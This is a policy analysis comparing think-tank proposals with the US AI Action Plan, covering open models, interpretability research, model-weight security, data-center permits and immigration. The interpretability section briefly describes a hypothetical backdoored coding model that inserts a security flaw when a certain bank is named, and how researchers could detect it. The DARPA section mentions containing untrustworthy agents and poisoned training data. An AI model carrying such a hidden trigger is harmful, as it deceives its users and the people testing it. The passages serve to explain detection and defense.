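| Support for open models without broad restrictions | FAI, R Street, AI Alliance, the Stanford centers | A "supportive environment", with release up to the developer | Adopted |
| An exception for models with strongly offense-favored capabilities | IFP | Nothing | Left out |
| Export controls on the most dangerous open models | Van Beek | Release up to the developer | Contradicted |
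| Prizes for American open models | IFP | Nothing | Left out |
| Free or subsidized hosting on NAIRR | IFP | More access to NAIRR, but no hosting for open models | Left out |
| A permanent or fully funded NAIRR | AI Alliance, the Stanford centers | Foundations for a lasting operation, with no law or money | Weakened |
| Purchasing rules that promote open models | FAI, AI Alliance | Easier purchasing of AI in general | Weakened |
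| "Open source diplomacy" | FAI | Export packages that include models, open or closed | Weakened |
| Research on secure sharing and benchmarks for openness | The Stanford centers | Nothing specific to open models | Left out |

The first grade is slightly generous because the plan's support for open models appears in the section's introduction rather than in a policy action. That support still addresses the main request of groups like R Street, which wanted the government to leave open developers alone.

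The prizes would have been easy to include in the plan. Agencies already had the legal authority to offer them, and the White House could have named one agency and one goal without committing to a sum. The exception was politically harder because officials would have had to tell some American companies not to publish their own models.

### Money, hosting and the 2026 exemption

In August 2025, soon after the plan's release, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for an Ai2 project to build open models for scientific research, including $75 million from the foundation. The award fits Ai2's request for public investment better than IFP's request for prizes, because the government chose the recipient in advance and bears more of the risk if the models perform poorly. Later that year the foundation invited proposals for a center to run NAIRR, in line with the plan's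 third action.

NIST has looked into hosting open models for government testers, whereas IFP wanted to help researchers and small companies. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* describes a notice in which NIST asked which companies could host and run open-weight models for the government's testing center. Agencies use such notices to find out what companies can offer, not to award contracts.

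The administration has since extended its hands-off approach to open models to safety reviews. After Trump's June 2026 order asked developers for early access to their most powerful models, officials wrote a framework for the voluntary reviews. On August 5, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models. AInauten's *Trump's AI testing plan is limited and vague*, citing Axios, describes a broader exemption that excludes open models from the framework and prevents officials from using it to restrict them after release. The White House had still not published the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders couldn't check how far the exemption goes.

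One practical reason for an exemption is that a university or small company may find it hard to delay a release and deal with a government review. Another is that officials can download and test an open model once it is out. But by then the developer can't fix the copies other people have, so the case for testing before release is strongest for open models, at least the most capable ones. IFP would have treated dangerous open models more cautiously than other models, while the framework apparently treats them less cautiously. If the exemption covers only lower-cost models, the most powerful open ones might still face review, depending on what "lower-cost" means.

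American open models still have to compete with Chinese ones. Meta led DeepSeek in downloads in March 2025, but downloads are a poor measure of quality or of how many people kept using a model after trying it. Chinese developers have continued to publish their weights, including those of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which CAISI has tested. None of the plan's five actions specifically favors American open models over Chinese ones. A small business that follows NTIA's advice to adopt an open model could choose a Chinese one. IFP's prizes and free hosting were meant to make that less likely.

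## Interpretability research and secure data centers

The Institute for Progress (IFP) thought American developers were spending too little on protecting the weights of their closed models from theft, and too little on finding out how their models work. It proposed federal research on both problems. It also proposed giving developers fast permits for enormous data centers if they made them secure enough to keep out foreign spies. The White House included a research program and the permits in the plan, but didn't make the permits conditional on that security.

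### Looking inside a model

Interpretability is research into how a model produces its outputs. Training sets a model's parameters automatically, so researchers can't trace an answer to a line of code that somebody wrote. The model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists many times before it answers. Researchers can record all of these numbers, but they have to work out what the numbers represent.

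Researchers can look for a pattern in the numbers a model computes that appears whenever the text concerns a certain subject. This shows only a correlation, so to learn whether the pattern affects the answer, they strengthen or suppress it and run the model again. Suppose someone has trained a coding model to add a security flaw whenever a prompt mentions a certain bank. Testers who never mention that bank won't see the flaw, but an interpretability researcher might find a pattern that ordinary prompts almost never activate, strengthen it, and see the flaw appear.

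The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, published *AI Forge* (2026), a guide to the open problems in interpretability. It describes many current methods as only correlational and warns that automatically generated explanations may be "fluent but unfaithful narratives". A wrong explanation can be worse than none if it persuades a military operator to trust the system.

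IFP hoped interpretability would give developers more precise control over models and a way to find back doors. It also thought researchers might extract new knowledge from models, since a model trained on scientific data may have learned patterns that scientists haven't noticed.

### Why companies might spend too little

IFP argued that the government should fund AI research even though, by its account, the private sector was already spending trillions of dollars on AI worldwide, because companies choose research with commercial uses. Models had become much more capable without similar progress in interpretability, security or robustness (a model's ability to keep working properly in unfamiliar conditions or under attack). IFP pointed to clean energy and the early internet as fields where federal money had changed the direction of research.

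This argument is partly open to doubt, because customers want reliable models, which gives developers a commercial reason to work on reliability. Some developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ interpretability researchers. The argument is stronger for basic research, because when a company publishes a general method for understanding models, its rivals can use it without paying for the research. DARPA later gave a similar reason for its own program, writing that national-security problems without an immediate commercial payoff were underfunded.

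IFP's case on security is the most convincing. Developers are racing each other, and a company that slows down to protect its models from the best Chinese hackers may fall behind one that doesn't. If someone steals a model with military uses, much of the harm falls on the country rather than the company. So each developer can make a sensible business decision that leaves the country with too little protection.

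### Research on the scale of the Human Genome Project

IFP wanted an interpretability program as ambitious as the Human Genome Project. Researchers would systematically map how current models process information to produce particular capabilities. Defense agencies could coordinate the work, and the military and intelligence services would describe in advance what kinds of interpretability they needed. IFP suggested paying for results through prizes of different sizes or promises to buy any technique that met stated criteria.

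The comparison with the genome conveys the scale of the effort but is misleading about the task. The genome has about three billion letters, so researchers could tell how much remained to be read, but there is no agreed point at which a model counts as understood, and developers replace their models every few months. IFP's stated criteria would help, because a judge can check a modest goal such as "detect this class of back door."

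IFP also wanted research on protecting the chips that run the models. Confidential computing, which shields data while a chip is working on it, was available for a whole rack of servers with the latest Nvidia chips but wasn't yet robust enough for a cluster. An attacker could physically probe a chip or gradually reconstruct secret data from its electromagnetic emissions, which vary with what the chip is calculating. IFP proposed a prize for enclosures that resist tampering or react to it without significantly slowing the chip. It wanted the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a publicly subsidized consortium, to coordinate fixes and share the patents widely, and NIST to find the gaps in existing hardware standards. The same protections would make location features in chips harder to spoof.

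The third project was formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software does what its specification says. Ordinary testing can't do this, because even a program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and a computer checking a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. A proof covers every pair, but writing one takes enormous effort. IFP's example was seL4, a small operating-system core that took five years to verify.

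IFP thought AI could make formal verification practical. Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a separate, much simpler program checks every step and rejects faulty proofs. IFP cited DeepSeek Prover V1.5, which had more than doubled earlier systems' success rates on tests of mathematical proof. Those tests start from precise statements, but old software that runs a water plant or a telephone exchange often has no precise statement of what it should do. IFP asked for datasets linking old code to specifications and proofs, so that future models could learn to write both, and for methods of verifying existing systems without rebuilding them. Its claim that verification proves code "bug-free" is too strong, because software can match its specification and still be wrong if the specification is wrong.

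### Security Level 4

A model's weights are files, and a thief who copies them doesn't need to repeat the training. If the files take up one terabyte, a thief could send them out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. Capping outgoing traffic from those machines at one megabit per second would stretch the theft to about three months, giving someone a better chance of noticing. The cap wouldn't stop an employee from walking out with a hard drive, so a secure site also needs to screen its staff and limit who can reach the machines.

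RAND, a research organization, has defined a series of security levels for model weights. IFP described Security Level 4 (SL-4) as the level at which a site can defend against routine attacks from top-tier cyber adversaries, meaning those that a state's hackers make on many targets as ordinary business. Defending against a state's top-priority operations requires SL-5, RAND's highest level, and a frontier model might well become the target of such an operation.

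IFP wrote that no AI training data center had reached SL-4 in practice, but thought one could within a few years. It wanted the Defense Department to build and run a pilot SL-4 cluster. Existing classified data centers protect secrets well, but they were not designed for huge numbers of chips exchanging data at high speed. The pilot would be a place to test access controls and monitoring, and to have friendly attackers look for weaknesses. The military could also use it to develop its own AI applications.

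### Permits in return for security

Companies would have learned from the pilot how to protect a cluster, and IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones" to give them a reason to do it. In these regions, developers could have quickly built clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. That is more than 30 times the power used by a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, about the largest then under construction, which uses around 150 megawatts.

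Training clusters don't have to be near their users, so the government could choose places where building is easy. IFP suggested federal land, existing nuclear plants, retired coal sites and areas suited to solar or geothermal power. Concentrating on a few regions would reduce the number of parties to negotiate with and let companies share the cost of power lines.

An "AI Infrastructure Czar" would oversee the effort. The Energy Department would lend money to convert old energy sites, and agencies would use emergency and national-security exceptions to shorten environmental reviews. The government would also use the Defense Production Act to move orders for gas turbines and transformers to the front of the queue. This wouldn't increase the supply of transformers, so ordinary utilities might have to wait longer for theirs.

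In return, companies with the most advanced sites would have to meet security standards. IFP wanted to begin with existing standards, such as the strictest rules for defense contractors and for cloud services that hold sensitive government data. It admitted that these weren't enough against the most sophisticated attackers, so officials would also help the companies directly with security design, staff screening and simulated attacks.

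Developers will accept the security requirements only if the faster permit is worth the extra work. If the zone saves a developer 12 months and the security work takes 4, the developer still gains 8 months and accepts. But if developers can get the same permit without the security work, they gain all 12 months, and a rival that does the work falls 4 months behind. The offer therefore works only while fast permits are scarce. ARI similarly wanted to attach conditions to leases of federal land, and Van Beek wanted to attach them to power from the grid.

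### What FAS and IAPS asked for

Like IFP, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) supported interpretability research and compared its proposal with the Human Genome Project. But FAS's *Securing American AI Leadership* describes a more open and civilian effort. Its "National Initiative for AI Explainability" would publish models, datasets and tools for anyone to use, and set common tasks on which researchers could compare their methods. It would also study which explanations help people, since a doctor and a software engineer may need different ones.

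FAS gave more detail than IFP about who would do the work. The president would launch the initiative by executive order, and OSTP would coordinate it. DARPA would lead the research, drawing on an explainable-AI program that ran from 2017 to 2021. NIST would write benchmarks, the National Science Foundation (NSF) would fund universities, and the Energy Department would supply computing power. The White House would ask Congress for several years of funding. FAS also wanted a legal safe harbor for outside researchers who test AI systems in good faith. It made no proposal for protecting model weights.

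IAPS gave much more attention to theft. It expected export controls to make American models a more tempting target, because a government that can't buy enough chips to train a model may try to steal one. It also doubted that even the richest companies could hold off a determined state without help. IAPS wanted NIST to write standards equivalent to SL-4 and SL-5, covering algorithms and training data as well as weights. A thief who learns how a developer trained its model may be able to build the next one. IAPS also wanted developers to get classified briefings on the hackers targeting them.

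IAPS proposed a list of research priorities rather than one large project. The list included hardware security, the behavior of groups of AI agents, and how models learn and reason. IAPS wanted these priorities in the government's annual research memo and in the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan. It also proposed new centers at the Energy Department's national laboratories to work on explainability and resistance to attack. IAPS offered companies help and standards but no equivalent of IFP's bargain, so a developer could have ignored the standards without losing anything.

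### What the plan contains

The White House accepted the case for interpretability. It wrote that technologists often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to use advanced AI where lives are at stake. DARPA is to launch a program with CAISI and NSF on interpretability, robustness and control (keeping a system within the limits its operators intend). The R&D strategic plan is to prioritize the same subjects, and several agencies are to organize a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for weaknesses.

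A separate section on theft has a single policy action, which is for the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to collaborate with leading developers on protecting their work from hackers, insiders and other threats. The section on high-security data centers for military and intelligence use calls for new technical standards and wider use of classified computing. The White House wrote that these sites must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which sounds closer to SL-5 than to SL-4.

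| Proposal | Asked by | What the plan contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interpretability program on the scale of the Human Genome Project | IFP, FAS | A DARPA program with no stated scale or budget | Weakened |
| AI security and reliability in the R&D strategic plan | IAPS | Priority for interpretability, control and robustness | Adopted |
| Research centers at national laboratories | IAPS | Nothing | Left out |
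| A safe harbor for outside researchers | FAS | A hackathon, with no legal protection | Weakened |
| Research on tamper-resistant hardware | IFP | Nothing | Left out |
| AI-assisted formal verification | IFP | Nothing | Left out |
| A pilot SL-4 data center | IFP | Wider use of classified computing, but no pilot | Left out |
| SL-4 and SL-5 standards for model weights | IAPS | Standards for high-security data centers | Weakened |
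| Direct government help against theft | IFP, IAPS | Collaboration with leading developers | Weakened |
| Special Compute Zones with a federal czar | IFP | Federal sites for large-scale development, with no zones or czar | Weakened |
| Faster permits for data centers | IFP, FAI | New exclusions and a streamlined process | Adopted |
| Protection against theft as a condition of permits | IFP | Nothing | Left out |

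The data-center standards are weaker than what IAPS wanted because they are meant to protect sites that handle government secrets. A private developer could train a frontier model in an ordinary data center without meeting them. The standards could still help if companies adopt them voluntarily, or if cloud providers that want military customers build all their new sites to meet them.

### Permits without the bargain

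The White House went somewhat further on environmental reviews than IFP had asked. Both wanted more categorical exclusions, which spare a project a detailed review if it belongs to a class that normally does little harm, and both wanted agencies to borrow exclusions from each other. IFP's examples were fairly modest, such as design work and building on already disturbed land, while the plan calls for exclusions covering data center projects more generally. It also calls for agencies to consider a nationwide Clean Water Act permit, loosen Clean Air Act rules, and find federal land for data centers and their power plants. FAI said these parts reflected many recommendations by its infrastructure director, Thomas Hochman.

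The permit section's title refers to speeding up construction "while Guaranteeing Security", but the section's only security action is to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of the computing, power and telecommunications equipment. This addresses part of IFP's concern about sabotage but would not stop someone from copying a model's weights from a site built entirely with American parts.

The plan's only action against theft is in a different section and is not tied to the permits, so a developer can build on federal land under the plan without accepting any help from the intelligence agencies. The White House did want agreements with operators that would give the Defense Department priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. Similar agreements could have covered security against theft.

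Security conditions on fast permits take time to write, and an early standard might force companies to spend money on the wrong defenses. A developer that disliked the terms could also build on private land or abroad. These problems support flexible conditions more than none, because once every data center qualifies for a fast permit, the government has to find some other reward for security or make it compulsory.

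### What the government has funded

DARPA announced its program, AI Forge, on June 1, 2026, more than ten months after the plan. It had held a workshop in January with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. The result was a list of 15 research challenges, which DARPA intends to update every six months. One is to make interpretability causal and reliable enough for operators to predict what a model will do. Another is to build secure enclosures for AI agents, assuming that the agents may not be trustworthy. A third is to find ways to limit the damage from malicious training data, since nobody can check all the data used to train a large model.

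Universities do the research, and companies and the government provide access to frontier models and computing power. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked which universities were interested. It had described one-year projects costing $750,000 to $3 million or more. GovSignals, which runs the program's website, says in *About AI Forge* that the first round capped each project at $1.5 million, excluding computing. Further calls were due about every six months. In late August the site listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

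DARPA's announcement and research guide don't give a total budget. If DARPA chose ten projects in each round and paid the maximum, it would spend $30 million a year. The Human Genome Project cost the American government about $2.7 billion over 13 years, or roughly $200 million a year, before adjusting for inflation. AI Forge also covers control and robustness, so interpretability would get only part of its money. The free computing narrows the gap, but AI Forge is probably a much smaller effort than IFP or FAS had in mind.

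The program expects researchers to release their work under permissive open-source licenses, which fits FAS's proposal. Its rules fit IAPS's proposal less well, because IAPS wanted new research centers at the national laboratories, whose staff can't take part. One year is short for basic research, though a team can apply again. The website later added a fourth area, AI assurance, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. NSF pays for related work outside the program, and its *Artificial Intelligence*, part of the agency's 2026 budget request, lists explainability and robustness among the subjects NSF will support.

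DARPA has also started CLARA, a program that resembles IFP's verification project but aims to make AI itself more dependable. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes how CLARA combines machine learning with automated reasoning so that people can check an AI system's conclusions through logical proofs. IFP wanted to use AI to verify ordinary software, including the old programs that run critical infrastructure. CLARA's methods might eventually help with that.

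The Pentagon has requested $4.2 billion to build its own AI infrastructure, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. Congress decides whether to grant such a request. Buying computers for the military wouldn't by itself produce the SL-4 methods that IFP wanted private developers to copy. The White House set no deadline for the data-center standards that might have described those methods.

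The plan's permitting actions moved fastest. Trump signed an executive order on data center permitting when the plan came out, and the law firm Davis Polk (2025) noted that the order echoed many of those actions. Agencies that lease federal land to developers can still write security terms into the leases, but they would have to do so site by site, and a developer that objects can now get a faster permit for a project elsewhere.

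## Why some proposals got in, and whether the submissions were the cause

The White House gave data centers faster permits without the security conditions IFP wanted. It also told officials to pursue chip smugglers but gave those officials no more money. The table sorts the main proposals covered so far by outcome and adds one on immigration.

| Proposal | Asked by | What the plan contains | Grade |
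|---|---|---|---|
| A national-security testing team at NIST | IFP, IAPS, ARI | CAISI leads evaluations of national-security risks | Adopted |
| DNA screening as a condition of research money | Johns Hopkins Center, NTI | A requirement with enforcement | Adopted |
| Support for open models without broad restrictions | FAI, R Street, AI Alliance, the Stanford centers | A "supportive environment" | Adopted |
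| Faster permits for data centers | IFP, FAI | New exclusions from environmental review | Adopted |
| Support for focused research organizations | FAI | Long-term agreements with them | Adopted |
| Access to unreleased American models | IFP, IAPS | A partnership with developers | Weakened |
| Higher export limits for chips with location features | IFP | Exploration of the features, with no reward | Weakened |
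| Interpretability research on the scale of the Human Genome Project | IFP, FAS | A DARPA program with no stated scale | Weakened |
| Compulsory disclosure by frontier developers | FAI, Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Nothing | Left out |
| Whistleblower protection at AI companies | ARI, Van Beek | Nothing | Left out |
| Safeguards for biological AI models | NTI | Nothing specific to biology | Left out |
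| A central chip registry | IAPS, FAI | Nothing | Left out |
| A larger budget for BIS | IFP | New tasks, but no money | Left out |
| Prizes for American open models | IFP | Nothing | Left out |
| Protection against theft as a condition of permits | IFP | Nothing | Left out |
| A review of AI-enabled mass surveillance | FAI | Nothing | Left out |
| Visa and green-card changes for AI specialists | IFP | Nothing | Left out |
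| Licenses from a new federal regulator | ControlAI | A drive to remove rules that hinder AI | Contradicted |
| Controls on the H20 chip | IFP, IAPS | No limit, while the government moved to reopen sales | Contradicted |

The 19 proposals are a selection, so the five that were adopted don't give a success rate. Counting each of IFP's visa proposals separately, for example, would add 11 more proposals that weren't adopted.

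### Skilled immigration

The Institute for Progress wrote that most AI researchers with doctorates in the United States were born abroad and that immigrants had founded 66% of the top AI start-ups. It listed twelve changes the administration could make to keep such people and attract more.

Some of the changes would shorten waiting times. The Labor Department could add AI jobs to Schedule A, its list of occupations short of workers, so that employers could skip the usual test of whether Americans are available. AI researchers could renew their visas without leaving the country. Other changes would make moving to the United States more attractive. Holders of the O-1 visa, for people with extraordinary ability, could openly plan to stay permanently, and their spouses could work. IFP also proposed a recruitment program modeled on Project Paperclip, which brought German scientists to the United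 States after the Second World War.

IFP used the administration's own language to present the list as a way to attract talent "contributing to AI dominance". Other groups also asked for immigration reform.

The plan includes none of the twelve changes. It focuses on training Americans, including the electricians and cooling technicians that data centers need. It also calls for federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers, but proposes no visa changes that would help them hire from abroad.

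Policy later moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on many new petitions for the H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. IFP's list mentioned the H-1B only once, in a proposal that the Defense Department use its full allotment of H-1Bs for defense research, but the payment works against the purpose of the whole list. For a start-up hiring an engineer at $150,000 a year, it would add two-thirds of a year's salary to the cost.

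### Five possible explanations

The president's objective for AI doesn't predict much about which proposals got in, because it is broad enough to support opposite policies. Dean Ball, the plan's main staff drafter, summed it up as "Achieve American AI dominance" in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. Faster permits and open models fit that objective well, but so do many of the proposals that failed. IFP wanted to keep the H20 from China to preserve America's lead, while Nvidia argued that selling China advanced chips would support American leadership by keeping Chinese customers dependent on American technology. Admitting more foreign researchers would also help the country lead, but it conflicted with Trump's aim of restricting immigration.

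Cost is a better guide to which proposals got in, because the drafters limited it. Ball said the policy actions had to be things agencies could do "with existing statutory authorities and budget". That would have ruled out IFP's request for more BIS funding, and it helps explain why the interpretability program came without a budget. Agencies could still spend money they already had. The plan calls for investment in automated laboratories, and Ball later mentioned a $100 million National Science Foundation program to build a network of them.

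But the plan left out many proposals that would have been easy to carry out. The government could have published a short notice confirming that the 2024 DNA screening framework still applied. IFP's proposal to let O-1 visa holders plan to stay in the United States called for a clarification in the State Department's manual.

The drafters' rule also excluded anything that needed a new law. None of the five adopted proposals needed Congress to act, while ControlAI's licensing system and IFP's proposal for private lawsuits against export violators did. But the plan also left out many proposals that agencies could have carried out under existing law. BIS had already restricted the H20 in April 2025, agencies could already offer prizes, and FAI's disclosure requirement relied on the Defense Production Act. IFP addressed its visa list to the administration rather than Congress, although it's debatable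 whether officials could reuse old green cards without a new law.

Support from several camps seems to have helped in some cases. IFP, FAI, ARI and the frontier developers' industry body all backed government testing, and both businesses and market-minded think tanks wanted open models. Ball advised people proposing policies to look for ideas that bring different coalitions together. But IFP, IAPS and FAI all proposed paying whistleblowers who expose chip smuggling, and the plan doesn't mention it. Focused research organizations did get into the plan, though only FAI, of the groups covered here, asked for them.

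The last explanation is that proposals failed when someone powerful opposed them. Nvidia stood to lose billions of dollars from controls on the H20, the chip industry fought compulsory location checks, and many of Trump's supporters want less immigration. This explains some failures that the other explanations don't, but it has exceptions too. Nobody powerful had an obvious reason to oppose prizes for open models or research on formal verification, yet the plan includes neither. The administration was also willing to face opposition on issues it cared enough about. In the plan, it threatened to limit funding for states with burdensome AI rules even though the Senate had just rejected a moratorium on such rules.

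Proposals that required new laws or new spending rarely got into the plan, and some that required neither were also left out. More of the latter failed because of opposition than because they fit poorly with the administration's aims.

### Reasons inside the White House

Ball's interviews suggest other reasons that have little to do with a proposal's merits. He told Statecraft that the plan doesn't specify what the chip controls should be because BIS writes its own rules. The plan only calls for the government to enforce whatever controls exist. By that reasoning, IFP's proposed limit on memory bandwidth and reward for location features didn't belong in the plan.

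Ball also gave a different reason for the cautious wording on location verification. He said he didn't have the technical knowledge to tell whether it would work or would create a security weakness, so he thought the government should look into it. The chip industry's objections may still have mattered to other officials, but Ball's uncertainty is enough to explain the word "explore".

Ball had stronger views on federal land. He deliberately emphasized it less than the Biden administration had, because he didn't think a shortage of land was slowing data centers down. He also disliked making the government a landlord, since officials could then put any condition they liked into a lease. He understood that IFP wanted to use federal land so that the government could demand better cybersecurity in return, and he was "more okay with" that version, though his worry about leases applies to it too.

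IFP's editors replied in a note to the interview that federal land's advantage is that one authority can handle approvals and permits. They added that on September 8, 2025, the Energy Department had invited proposals for AI data centers at Idaho National Laboratory and required each to include a security plan. IFP therefore got a small version of its bargain from an agency within two months of the Action Plan's release.

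The drafters may have left out some proposals simply because they wanted a short document. Ball told *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), a podcast on AI law and policy, that officials had turned down "a lot of great ideas" from the public comments to keep the plan short and focused. A proposal's absence is therefore weak evidence that anyone in the White House objected to it.

### How Ball wrote the plan

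Before joining the government, Ball was a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and a non-resident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), according to FAI's *Dean Ball*. Soon after the November 2024 election, he published an article on what he thought the government should do about AI. People about to join the administration read it and contacted him, he said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*. He then got to know Michael Kratsios, the future head of OSTP, who offered him a job.

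Ball started at OSTP in mid-April 2025, according to MeriTalk, about a month after the comment period closed. He told Statecraft that by late April the text was about 75% similar to the version the White House published in July.

That left Ball very little time to study the comments before most of the text was in place. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 721 submissions from organizations would have taken him 240 hours, or six full working weeks. But OSTP had been in charge of the plan since January, and Ball said only that he "personally held the pen" for most of the process, so his colleagues could have sorted through the comments or begun drafting before he arrived.

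By his own account, he had done most of the research behind the plan before he joined the White House. He found that officials there had almost no time to develop new policies and needed to arrive with their ideas already worked out. A think tank therefore had a better chance of influencing him through articles and conversations before April 2025 than through a document submitted to the government in March.

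Ball described the value of the comments as "heavy-tailed", meaning that a few were extremely helpful and most contributed much less. His main example was a set of specific, practical comments about power for data centers, which helped him learn the subject quickly. He also read comments from groups representing dairy farmers, whose perspective on AI he had never considered. He wanted a section on agriculture but dropped it because he didn't have enough proposals he was confident in.

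Ball's remark about power is the best direct evidence that submissions influenced the plan, and it fits the plan itself, which covers energy and permits at length. But he described the helpful comments only by subject and didn't say who wrote them, so his remark doesn't show that any particular group had influence. The comments may also have taught him about the subject without giving him a specific policy.

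He estimated that he also met hundreds of people from outside the government, possibly more than a thousand, to gather ideas and feedback. A think tank with a detailed submission would probably also have published papers and asked for meetings, so it is hard to isolate the submission's effect.

From late April to July, Ball spent most of his time getting agencies to agree to the text. He generally showed each agency only the parts that concerned it, because he feared a government-wide review would produce unhelpful comments and kill good ideas. The Commerce Department saw nearly everything because so many of the actions involved it. White House offices received the full text about a month before publication. Ball also used AI to simulate agencies' objections, so he could adjust a proposal before officials saw it.

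The agencies had considerable influence at this stage. According to Frazier and colleagues, the discussions covered whether to take some actions at all, and officials changed the scope of others because an agency lacked the staff or money. A proposal could therefore have been stronger in April than in July. Only the drafts could show whether IAPS's request for classified tests by named agencies, for example, lost its detail because the agencies objected or because Ball never included it.

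Ball is the best available witness, but he has reasons to describe the process favorably. He was proud of the plan, and someone who writes most of a document can easily overestimate how much of it came from him. His recollections also differ slightly. In August 2025 he said the plan included everything he had cared deeply about and pushed for. A year after the plan, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he regretted leaving out material he was passionate about, on AI in hospital record-keeping and at the Department of Veterans Affairs. He said there hadn't been time for it.

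### Ball's ties to think tanks

Ball left the White House in August 2025 and returned to FAI as a senior fellow. In 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy. A skeptic of the process could reasonably point out that the plan's main drafter came from and returned to a group that had submitted proposals, then joined a company the plan affects.

His ties to FAI gave the group an obvious way to influence the plan, since he knew its staff and its work. But the plan left out several proposals from Samuel Hammond, who wrote FAI's submission, including compulsory disclosure, a review of mass surveillance and a chip registry. In FAI's response to the plan, Hammond said that monitoring the top AI companies had "long been my primary recommendation". The proposals that succeeded, such as open models and faster permits, were popular well beyond FAI.

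The move to OpenAI came too late to be much evidence about the plan. Ball had been publishing his views on AI policy since early 2024, and the plan is broadly consistent with them. He also knew people at IFP. The Statecraft interviewer, who works there, mentioned having played on the same trivia team as Ball. IFP still failed to get most of its distinctive proposals into the plan.

Personal connections of this kind result partly from how OSTP works. Congress gives it a small budget, so many of its staff formally belong to other agencies, universities or nonprofits while they work there. Ball thought it had 25 to 30 people when he left, and had heard it had roughly 150 under Biden. An office that small has to rely on outsiders for ideas, and hiring one of them is a quick way to get many.

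### What FAI and Johns Hopkins claim

FAI described the plan's actions on science as "in line with" its recommendations and said the plan's approach to open models "parallels" them. These are claims of agreement rather than influence. FAI came closer to claiming influence when it said the permitting actions reflect its infrastructure director's work.

Automated laboratories show how hard it is to assign credit. FAI had asked for them, but Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that he had been promoting automated experiments "for a long, long time". If he already wanted them, the plan would probably have included them without FAI's submission. FAI might have influenced him earlier, or he might have influenced FAI, where he was a fellow.

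The Johns Hopkins Center made similar claims in its guide to the plan, where it described three of the plan's actions as its own main recommendations: DNA screening, security evaluations of AI, and research on how to measure and evaluate models. The last two correspond to a single request from the Center, for biological tests, so the overlap is a little smaller than the list suggests.

Hopkins also acknowledged other sources for these ideas. She noted that Trump's May 2025 order and Biden's AI order had already covered DNA screening. CAISI's role in testing frontier models matched both the June announcement that created the center and a national security memorandum on AI. She said the plan's testbeds resembled another part of Biden's order.

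These earlier decisions weaken the case that the submissions caused the plan's wording. The Center sent its submission in March 2025, before the May order and before CAISI existed, so it could in theory have influenced both. But it came too late to influence Biden's order, and it asked Trump to preserve a screening framework that the government already had. The Center may have helped to keep the policy in place, but it didn't introduce it.

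Companies asked for some of the same things, which makes it even harder to credit a think tank with getting a proposal adopted. The Frontier Model Forum wanted voluntary government tests, and the frontier developers' submissions focused on infrastructure. An official who approved faster permits could have been responding to the companies that wanted to build data centers, to the think tanks, or to neither.

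Advocacy groups also have a reason to point out their successes, since donors and future recruits want to see results. These claims can mislead even when they are accurate. Suppose a group makes 40 recommendations and the administration already intended to do a quarter of them. The group can truthfully list ten matches even if nobody in the White House read its submission. FAI and Hopkins both mentioned things they thought were missing, which makes their accounts more credible, but neither compared its matches with what the administration would have done anyway.

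### Looking for a distinctive match

Better evidence would be a phrase or policy instrument that appears in only one submission and then in the plan. A draft from before March 15 could show which ideas the White House already had, and an official could also name a submission that changed the text. Ball said the first draft existed only on very few people's computers, so outsiders can't easily compare it with the submissions.

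IFP's submission is a good test of whether the drafters copied proposals, because it contains so many unusual measures. It proposed "Special Compute Zones" for data centers, a list of "Restricted LPP Destinations", a memory bandwidth limit of two terabytes per second, and free hosting of open models on NAIRR. None of these is in the plan, so the drafters probably did not copy whole proposals from IFP, although they could have taken a general aim and removed the details that needed funding or were another agency's responsibility.

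The plan's support for high-security data centers is closer to IFP's proposal for a pilot cluster run by the Defense Department. But the Statecraft interviewer noted that the Biden administration had also discussed data center security, and the plan leaves out the pilot, the most distinctive part of IFP's request.

The closest matches to the plan come from FAI. Its submission and the plan both mention focused research organizations by name, but people in science policy had been promoting them for years. FAI's separate paper on exports and the plan both use the term "full-stack" and name the same three finance agencies. The term is common in the technology industry, and those agencies are the obvious ones to finance exports, but the combination still suggests that FAI may have influenced this part of the plan. If it did, the paper is a likelier source than the submission, and the idea could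 plausibly have reached the White House through Ball's connection to FAI.

The plan uses the phrase "location verification", as FAI and IAPS did, while IFP wrote about "geolocation". The shared wording may mean only that the drafters knew the usual term, which also came up in Congress during the debate over the Chip Security Act.

### Who got a say

People who sent a comment had far less access than those who could arrange a meeting. Most individuals wrote about AI and copyright, but Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that Trump had since leaned toward AI development on that issue. Thousands of similar comments therefore had no visible effect on the president's position, perhaps because most gave officials no specific proposal.

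Nathan Labenz, who hosts that podcast, questioned why the White House hadn't released a draft for public feedback. He thought far more people would have read and commented on a draft than had contributed, and that a field changing as fast as AI needed quick feedback. Ball sympathized, and said one thing he had disliked about working in government was losing public criticism of his ideas. But he thought a public draft could alarm companies, disrupt trade negotiations and give opponents inside the government a chance to block proposals.

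Those risks are real, but a draft would also have given people something specific to respond to. In March 2025, they had to guess which of about twenty broad topics the White House would act on and how. Ball acknowledged that agencies regularly publish draft regulations for comment, even though those can also alarm companies. The White House could, for example, have released its strategic objectives without the policy actions and asked how best to achieve each one.
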